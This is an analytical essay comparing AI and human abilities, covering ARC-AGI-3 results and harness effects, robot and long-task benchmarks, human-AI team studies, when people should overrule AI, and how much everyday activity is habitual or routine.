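The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press one of a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so players have to experiment to learn what each key does and how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would be little help.

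The organisers say that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this figure describes what a group can do collectively, on games chosen because some people could finish them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level at their first attempt.

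Individuals did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players won 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Low effort may explain some of the failures, since the median failed attempt in the full study lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20.

AI systems earn points for using few actions as well as for winning. For each level that a system completes, the score is

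level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as this gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a system that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7 per cent. The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. It could barely get through the introductory levels.

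| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5, and the December scores from Faisal. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only its written notes between moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

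GPT-6 Astra's two scores therefore came from the same model under different conditions. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is a fair measure of about six months' progress, because the model had to rely on its own notes in both cases. The further rise to 99.9 per cent shows how much a better memory helps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official set-up held its models back in this way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent, scored with the adapter, and the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

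Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning before each move. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning switched off. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning off but 17.5 per cent on the lowest reasoning setting. It may have done better with reasoning off because it put more of its working into the notes, which carried over to the next move.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. But the human players could remember their earlier thinking, so the adapter seems closer to their conditions. A harness designed for particular games may not help with others. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another, presumably because the designers' strategy suited only the first.

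With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. In March 2026, working out a small unfamiliar game quickly was one of the best-supported human advantages over AI, but people had lost it by September. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite aims.

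People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for a win. This gap may not last. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* put the cost of OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI test at about $2,900 a puzzle. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's model later scored 98 per cent on that test at 52 cents a puzzle.

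### Learning from little experience

Astra's success at new games came after an enormous amount of training. Children are far more sample-efficient than language models at learning a language from scratch, meaning that they need much less experience to reach a given level of skill. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

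There are good reasons for this difference. A child can point at something and ask what it is, while a model in its first stage of training is given text it has no part in choosing. The child also sees and touches the things that words refer to, and starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. Building a larger model of the same kind will not by itself change any of this.

The raw ratio exaggerates the child's advantage, though, because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and several programming languages from its text. A fairer comparison would test only what a 13-year-old knows. In the first BabyLM contest in 2023, the best small models did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar, at least, may require far less text than developers use.

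For most practical purposes, how quickly a trained system can pick up a new task matters more than how much training it needed first. Developers pay for the original training once and can then copy the result. A company that wants help with its accounts doesn't care how much text the model was trained on in 2025, just as it doesn't care how long a human accountant took to learn to talk. When measured on how quickly it picked up new tasks, Astra beat the typical successful player in most levels of ARC-AGI-3.

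People are better than AI at keeping what they learn. Someone who starts a job in January has usually learned a great deal by June, such as which customers complain and which forms nobody reads. Developers normally fix a language model's internal settings before release, so it carries lessons from one week to the next only if they are in a record it can consult. The difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much forgetting can hurt a model's performance and how much a better record can help. This weakness comes from how developers build and sell models, and it could shrink quickly if they found a safe and cheap way to update a model as it works.

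The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims a deeper difference. It argues that today's models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about models fits their recent progress in mathematics and programming, but the claim about people seems too strong. A brilliant physicist who knows no medicine will reason badly about a patient's symptoms, and Magnus Carlsen would need time to become any good at Go. People can start on an unfamiliar problem with very little knowledge, but they rarely do well at it until they have learned more.

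### Eyes and hands

Models can now describe most photographs well, but they have been poor at visual tasks that are hard to put into words, such as following one line through a tangle. On BabyVision, a set of such tasks published in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 per cent and adults scored 94.1. A likely reason is that these models turn a picture into something close to a verbal description and reason about that, so they lose any details the description leaves out. Google has since released stronger models, and the gap seems likely to close once developers train for such tasks.

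High scores on the earlier ARC puzzles are weak evidence that models see well, because models can receive each grid as rows of numbers. A better test is to give a model a camera and a body. In November 2026, the company Artificial Analysis published results for nine language models that each controlled the same simulated humanoid robot, which had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model practised every task five times and was then tested in scenes with different furniture and lighting.

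The nine models could find a route through an unfamiliar room, but they struggled to pick things up. All nine earned full marks for crossing a warehouse without moving the packages in the way. None got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

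The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and averaged 71.0, a score that includes credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, scored 46.1 on the same test. Language models are therefore improving fast at directing a robot, though none of those tested could do the laundry.

Robots struggle to match human hands partly because most of them have a much weaker sense of touch. Each human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, which let us notice that a wet plate is slipping and tighten our grip before it falls. Developers also lack training data, since the internet is full of text and pictures but has few records of how hard to squeeze a wet plate. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself in a few days, while a real robot arm can practise only in real time. Simulators help, but they don't accurately reproduce how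 cloth folds or a sponge compresses. Pothos and Widdows attribute chatbots' present limits to their lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. The lack of a body fits these results well, but it is harder to name a task that AI fails because it lacks awareness.

Better engineering can still make a large difference. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which the company Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, a task a person could do in a few seconds. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and typically took 4 minutes.

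Ten successes out of ten with three bottles is still a staged feat, because the engineers choose the objects and the table, and somebody is there to start again if a bottle rolls away. In a home, a robot has to cope every day with wet glasses, toys on the stairs and a cat. If it handles 40 objects a day and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will drop or misplace something on about one day in three. Reducing this to about one day in 250 would require a success rate of 99.99 per cent per object. A short video cannot show the difference, because a robot with either success rate would probably handle every object in it correctly. A convincing test would require putting robots in many ordinary homes for months and counting how often somebody had to step in.

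Driving shows that machines can eventually become reliable. It was once a popular example of a skill machines would struggle with, but Narayanan now considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers, though he notes that Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Driving may also have been an easier problem than housework, because a household robot has to handle objects constantly rather than avoid them.

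### Long work with a vague goal

AI has also made rapid progress on longer tasks at a computer. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in fields such as software and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected a problem in its method that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It then estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

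In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To measure longer ones, it would need many tasks that take a skilled person several days, and would have to pay people to do them. A flat line on its chart after this point would therefore not be evidence that AI had stopped improving.

A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two days, because it fails at half the tasks of that length. If a project consisted of five such tasks, all essential, the model would complete it about 3 per cent of the time. People fail at long tasks too, but an employee who is stuck usually notices and asks a colleague, while a model may hand in something wrong. METR's tasks also have clear aims and definite ways to score the result, which much long work lacks.

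Tests of computer use can be hard to interpret for another reason. In the original OSWorld test of 2024, which involves operating ordinary programs, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best model about 12 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now describes the model of that name as the world's best at using a computer, but this compares it with other models, not with office workers. Scores also depend on whether unfinished work counts. A model that does nine of the ten steps in every task could score 90 per cent with partial credit and zero for complete tasks, and someone who wants a finished report needs the second figure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI used partial credit when it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

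Research is a good example of long work with a vague goal, because part of the job is to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished research meant for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

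These case studies suggest that writing code and running experiments are no longer the main obstacle. But there are too few of them to show how far AI is behind people, and they lack a human baseline. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submitted papers. If another competent team had a 50 per cent chance of satisfying the original researchers each time, it would also fail both times a quarter of the time. The researchers may also have preferred their own approach. A stronger study would give the same questions to new human teams and AI agents, and hide from the judges which work came from which group.

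This weakness probably comes from the lack of a quick and accurate way to check the work, which Narayanan suspects also limits AI at legal argument. The obstacle is part of the task, so it affects people too. A lawyer may argue a few hundred cases in a career and often never learns whether a different argument would have won.

### Deciding what is worth doing

In every test so far, people set the goal, even when the system had to find out what it was. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to discover what counted as winning, but a designer had already decided that. People also chose the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its mathematical model. Choosing a good problem may take as much ability as solving it.

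In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an assigned research idea from either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher as proposals. After the projects were complete, ratings of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the model's ideas no longer scored higher.

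This is some evidence that people were better at choosing research that would work out. However, the model dated from 2024, and the reviewers who overrated its proposals were experts, so the experiment also reflects badly on human judgement. People may be better than AI at deciding what is worth doing and still be far from the best possible. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, focused on tasks that require new ideas. To be a good measure, its score would have to depend on how the ideas turned out, because the reviewers' first impressions were such a poor guide.

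Other choices depend less on predicting results than on what people want. If a town can afford either a clinic or a bridge, AI may be able to forecast how many patients the clinic would treat and how much time the bridge would save. The residents could accept both forecasts and still disagree about which to build. AI could ask them all and suggest a compromise, perhaps better than the council would. But if the residents have the right to make the final decision, they have it because the town is theirs, and they would keep that right even if AI were better at every part of the planning.

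## How much do tools, teams and institutions raise human ability?

A town council choosing between a clinic and a bridge will probably consult engineers, maps and spreadsheets, and perhaps an AI system. Calling a machine "superhuman" compares it with the best people working without such help. This comparison is a good way to find out what the machine can do, but it may exaggerate how far AI is ahead of people in practice, because they rarely do important work unaided.

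In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not fix human ability. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but more knowledge and better technology allow them to change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI matters because of power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people gain power from every new tool, including AI. They therefore compare AI with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

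In principle, people with AI never have to do worse than AI alone, because someone who accepts every answer from a system gets the same score as the system, even if they know nothing about the subject. A beginner who copies a chess program's moves will play far better than Magnus Carlsen without choosing any of them. People still improve the result only if a person and an AI system together do better than the system alone.

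Katja Grace also argues that the human baseline moves as tools improve, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which questions the usual argument that advanced AI would destroy humanity. An AI system that made art by itself would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used an image generator. Grace accepts that an independent system would keep some advantages, such as not having to stop and operate a tool. Avoiding that delay matters most for small, quick tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic helps a shopper compare prices at every shelf in a supermarket, but it helps less when buying a house, because the buyer has time to use a calculator.

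### How much ability comes from other people

Grace also disputes the idea that humans dominate other species because each of us is so intelligent. She imagines a Stone Age genius called Alice and an ordinary modern American called Bob. Fetching water might take Alice a whole day, but Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to other people's discoveries and to their systems for trade and communication.

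*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, by the anthropologist Henrich (2023), describes an 1854 expedition in which Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men across the isthmus of Darien in Panama. Strain ignored advice from the Cuna people, who had lived well in the forest there for centuries. His men were experienced outdoorsmen, but when their fishhook broke they could not make another that worked. They poisoned themselves with local plants and animals, and six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

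Henrich concludes that people depend on knowledge that builds up over generations, often without anyone understanding it. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize. The ash releases a vitamin and prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked the cooks about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom.

If human success depends on learning from others, young children should already be unusually good at it. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving physical and social tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards and judging quantities. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying the solution to a puzzle.

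| Group | Physical tasks (per cent correct) | Social tasks (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 | 74 |
| Chimpanzees | 68 | 33 to 36 |
| Orangutans | 59 | 33 to 36 |

The chimpanzees even beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward. This is good evidence that humans don't start out better at every kind of thinking. It is weaker evidence about why adults are so far ahead of apes, since children's brains keep growing while they learn from other people. All the animals had to learn from a human experimenter, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children.

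Culture seems to multiply individual ability more than replace it, so a person's own intelligence still matters. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which groups produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time, but people's reasoning played an important part in the innovations. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* adds that learning from others is unreliable in a population whose members know too little, because learners have nothing dependable to copy.

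Even an "unaided" human baseline therefore includes much help from other people. Carlsen plays without a computer, but he has studied openings that others worked out over centuries. A test that excluded everything he had learned from others would measure very little of what we mean by human chess ability.

### Does a person improve on AI alone?

Chess was an early test of whether people and computers do better together. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 1998 he drew a match of this kind 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

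In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were better at deciding which positions the computers should examine and what to do when the programs disagreed.

This advantage did not last. Programs are now so strong that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, a person on a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly every game is now a draw. The results no longer show much about what people add, because even a perfect player might not win more often.

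*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The combination of people and AI beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when AI was better. The table's first two rows come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, and the third comes from a 2026 study of business forecasts.

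| Task and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds (per cent correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (per cent correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Ranking new ventures (correlation with results) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Participants kept most of their own right answers about the birds and took the AI's where they were unsure. On the hotel reviews they did little better than guessing, and they were presumably no better at telling when the AI was wrong.

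These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer systems have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

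Choosing the better performer after seeing the results makes this second comparison slightly unfair, because the winner may have been lucky. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 results, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain the whole gap. A bigger concern is that the second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and these vary widely. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

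The same analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work. This makes sense, since neither then has to overrule the other. But the analysis describes these findings as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### Ranking new ventures

The business study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), tested AI against people with relevant experience. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, so nobody could look up the results. AI models compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with business degrees.

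Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put about 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 67 per cent for the best investor and 56 per cent for the managers' combined ranking. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the investor's headroom was at least (79 − 67) / (79 − 50), or 0.41. Thirty projects are too few to be sure of the exact gap, and the model's lead over this investor fell just short of statistical significance.

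The managers did much better at picking the biggest successes. Their top five picks raised 85 per cent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's picks. Most of their mistakes were about projects that raised little money, which would matter less to someone choosing where to invest.

When the researchers merged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, its correlation with the actual results fell from 0.74 to 0.67. This was a calculation after both had finished, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had worked together. It does show when a weaker partner can help. If m is the model's correlation with the results, p the person's, and k the correlation between their two rankings, giving both equal weight produces a correlation of roughly

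(m + p) / √(2(1 + k))

The model scored 0.74, the investor 0.45 and the merged ranking 0.67, which implies that k was about 0.58. If k had been 0.2, the merged ranking would have scored 0.77 and beaten the model, because more of what the investor knew would have been new to the model, even with the investor's accuracy unchanged.

In this study, the people and the models judged from the same short summaries, whereas a real investor might have met the founders or tried the product. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a better machine makes the result worse, but accept that this may not happen where people have richer information. They think people may contribute most by choosing the questions and information beforehand and acting on the forecast afterwards.

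### When should a person overrule AI?

In many jobs, AI proposes an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Suppose AI answers a share a of yes-or-no questions correctly. The person overrules a share s of its right answers, spoiling them, and a share f of its wrong answers, fixing them. Together they get

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

of the questions right. This beats the AI's own score only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). When AI is right 73 per cent of the time, as with the hotel reviews, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90 per cent the ratio is 9, and at 99 per cent it is 99. A reviewer who was a real help last year can therefore make this year's system worse without having become any less careful.

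When people work with AI, knowing when to leave its answers alone may matter more than cognitive ability. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people with higher cognitive test scores made better forecasts than others when they worked alone, but hardly any better when they worked with AI. Those who combined well with AI scored higher than other users on intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. However, only 35 people worked alone. If most of those who worked with AI largely copied it, their own ability would have made little difference to the accuracy of their forecasts anyway.

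### AI can have tools and colleagues too

Tools can also raise the ability of AI systems, which can use a calculator, search the internet and run other programs. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with each other, so the importance of culture may even favour AI. A model can read about pellagra in seconds, but it cannot learn a custom this way if nobody has written it down.

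Her argument works better against a single AI system than against many copies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. We should not expect one machine that is somewhat cleverer than a person to match such a project. But a developer with enough computers could run a hundred thousand copies of that machine, which would come much closer to matching the project's workforce.

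Copies of an AI model also tend to make the same mistakes. In the Kickstarter study, most versions of GPT-5 produced very similar rankings, and combining all the models did worse than using the best one. Combining the rankings of the two strongest models, which came from different companies, raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, though this could be chance. Derex and Boyd found that innovation went furthest in large groups whose members were only partly connected. Something similar may be true of AI, in which case developers would get more from varied systems than from copies that share the same ideas.

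People who direct a group of AI systems can claim its achievements as their own, much as a general claims a victory. On Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, those achievements would count as human power no matter how little the people understood of the work. That is reasonable if they can direct and stop the systems, but the group's performance doesn't show whether they can.

### Performance and authority

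A person contributes to performance if the results would be worse without them, and has authority if they have the right to decide or must answer for the outcome. The same person can have both roles. An AI system may predict a patient's chances of surviving an operation better than she can, but she knows how much pain she is prepared to accept. Telling the system this improves its advice. She would still have the right to refuse the operation even if the system could predict her wishes perfectly.

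Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Specification often improves performance, since saying exactly what one wants can be a large part of a project, such as commissioning software. AI can help by asking good questions, and may eventually need less explanation. Oversight improves performance only if the overseer notices real mistakes and doesn't introduce too many new ones.

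A human reviewer can be worth having even when they lower an AI's average accuracy. Suppose a reviewer of 10,000 decisions causes 400 extra errors that cost £10 each, or £4,000 in total. If the AI would also make one error costing £100,000, a reviewer with only a one in ten chance of catching it would save £10,000 on average, which is more than the £4,000 lost. The benefit is hard to measure because such errors are rare. People who watch a reliable machine for long periods also tend to stop paying attention.

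Grace points out that people may also prefer a less capable combination of people and simpler tools when they cannot verify how an AI system will behave. Human control then guards against unexpected behavior, and better evidence about the system could make it unnecessary. Other reasons for human authority would remain. For example, we may want a judge to answer to the public for a prison sentence even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. If involving the judge lowers accuracy, we are accepting more errors to have someone accountable, and a court should not present the judge's role as a safeguard against error.

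People with authority over an AI system also need enough time to use it. An official who has to sign 400 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every action tends to lead to approval without real review, or to lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer methods such as regular audits, monitoring, and automatic limits that stop a system when something goes wrong. The official could also let the system handle undisputed cases and spend an hour on each of eight appeals, with the power to reverse the decision and change the rule behind it.

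## How much of human activity needs people's strongest abilities?

An official with 72 seconds for each decision has little chance to use their judgement, however good it is. Many activities that don't involve AI also make little use of people's strongest abilities. People shower, commute and answer ordinary emails without using anything like the reasoning that GPQA Diamond tests. If most human activity is similar, AI could take over a great deal of it even if its best reasoning were worse than ours.

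Arguments that much of human activity doesn't need people's strongest abilities often mix up three claims: much of what people do is habitual, much paid work is routine, and some work produces little of value. The first two give some reason to think that AI could do an activity without matching people's best reasoning, but the third doesn't, because work that produces little of value can still be very difficult. For example, a lawsuit may take two brilliant lawyers a year of hard work and leave both clients where they started.

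### Life on autopilot

*Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) found that habits made up 35 per cent of the activities American students recorded in one study and 43 per cent in another. An activity counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location". The students filled in a diary when a watch chimed each hour. In the first study, 70 students recorded a single activity at each chime for a day. In the second, 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime for two days. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) gives about 45 per cent for studies that also included people who weren't students.

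This definition measures repetition rather than ease, so a student who works on hard mathematics problems at the same desk every evening has a habit. The students also recorded what they were thinking about in their diaries. During habits, their thoughts were on something else 60 per cent of the time in the smaller study and 51 per cent in the larger one, compared with 29 and 36 per cent during other activities. Multiplying the percentages for habits by the share of activities that were habitual suggests that 21 or 22 per cent of everything the students did was habitual and done while thinking about something else. This estimate is approximate because the researchers calculated the percentages for each person and then averaged them.

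*How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, found more habit. For a week, 105 adults in the UK and Australia received six messages a day asking what they were doing, whether they had started it without thinking, how automatically they were doing it, and whether they had intended to do it. They had started 65 per cent of their activities out of habit and were carrying out 88 per cent of their activities habitually.

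The 88 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds because it includes any activity that habit helps with even in part, as the news site Silicon Canals explains. Jogging along an unfamiliar route while watching for each turn would count, because the jogger's legs move automatically. The participants were also volunteers, mostly women, and had to report on mental processes they were barely conscious of. Unlike Wood and colleagues, the researchers did not check whether people had often done the same thing before, so some of these automatic actions may not have been habits.

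The 65 per cent figure measures only how activities began. A surgeon may walk into the operating theatre at eight every Tuesday out of habit, then spend four hours on a difficult operation. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) reports that work, study and volunteering made up 21.7 per cent of the reported activities. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) adds that habit was about as likely to start an activity at work as in leisure time. These results don't show how much of a working day requires hard thought.

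People had intended 76 per cent of their activities, including many of the habitual ones, and only about 17 per cent were both habitual and unintended. Habit can also work better than deliberation. *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) cites a 2017 experiment in which people offered a reward tended to deliberate more, and those who deliberated did worse than those who relied on habit. Deliberate reasoning is therefore not always a person's strongest ability for a task. An experienced typist, for example, will slow down when thinking about each finger.

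Tasks that people do by habit are not necessarily easy for AI. Most adults can load a dishwasher while thinking about something else, but leading language models could hardly do it at all with a simulated robot. People don't need much conscious reasoning to use a skill they have learned well, but a machine still has to acquire that skill.

### People who are not concentrating

Sarah Constantin (2019) draws a more radical conclusion from inattention in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She argues that with its early language model GPT-2, OpenAI had managed to "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". The text samples OpenAI published looked completely normal to her when she only skimmed them, but she noticed absurdities when she read closely. One sample described unicorns with a distinctive horn and then gave them four horns each. In another, the morning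 mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

Constantin suspects that people also produce a lot of language this way. She cites the economist Robin Hanson, who found in 18 years of marking essays that the typical student learns mainly which words go together. Most students get an exam question wrong when its answer differs from what those associations suggest. Hanson thinks similar associations are enough for most polite conversation. Constantin also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple mathematical problem.

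Her best evidence is about reading, and it doesn't carry over easily to writing or speaking. Someone who misses a reference to a four-horned unicorn while skimming may never write anything so muddled. One reader replied that GPT-2's text was incoherent in a way they rarely saw from people, even online, and asked for examples of similar human writing.

The title is also overstated. People keep their capacity for general cognition while they aren't using it. If police close the road, a driver who is thinking about dinner can start paying attention and work out another route. A system with only the autopilot couldn't do that. Constantin suspected in 2019 that effortful reasoning was generally beyond machine learning, but models now write original mathematical proofs, so that is no longer a safe assumption.

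Her argument does explain how a weak system can pass for a person wherever nobody reads closely. If staff only skim their company's monthly newsletter, a model with poor reasoning could write it without anyone noticing the difference. That wouldn't make the model as good as the previous writer, because an employee who tried to follow an instruction in the newsletter might find that it made no sense.

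### Work that follows rules

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the standard account of routine work in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked whether a programmer could write down rules for each one. They called a task routine if the answer was yes. Some of their examples were:

| | A programmer can write the rules | Nobody can fully state the rules |
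|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Keeping records, calculating | Diagnosing patients, legal writing, managing people |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving a truck |

The model in "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) predicts that as computers become cheaper, employers will use them instead of people for tasks with clear rules. Professionals and managers become more productive because computers give them cheap records and calculations. Cleaners and drivers are affected much less. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model fairly well. Industries that adopted computers more quickly also moved more of their labour from routine tasks to mental work without fixed rules.

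This sense of "routine" is narrower than the everyday one. Driving home is routine for most adults because it is habitual and needs little new reasoning, but nobody could have written a complete set of rules for it. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to say how. People often find a skill harder to explain once practice has made it automatic. Some of the most habitual human activities were therefore among the hardest to automate with conventional programming.

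Machine learning weakened this obstacle, because developers who have enough examples, or a reliable way to score results, don't need anyone to state the rules. Diagnosis, legal writing and driving are all on the difficult side of the table, and AI now does at least some of each. The 2003 model still describes well what employers did with ordinary software, but its boundary no longer shows what a computer can do, and we have to test AI on real work to find out.

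### Two tests with paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up a stage plan for a touring band. Experts compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional without knowing which is which. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of these comparisons, GPT-5 38.8 per cent and GPT-4o 12.4 per cent, according to figures in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, which describes them as wins alone.

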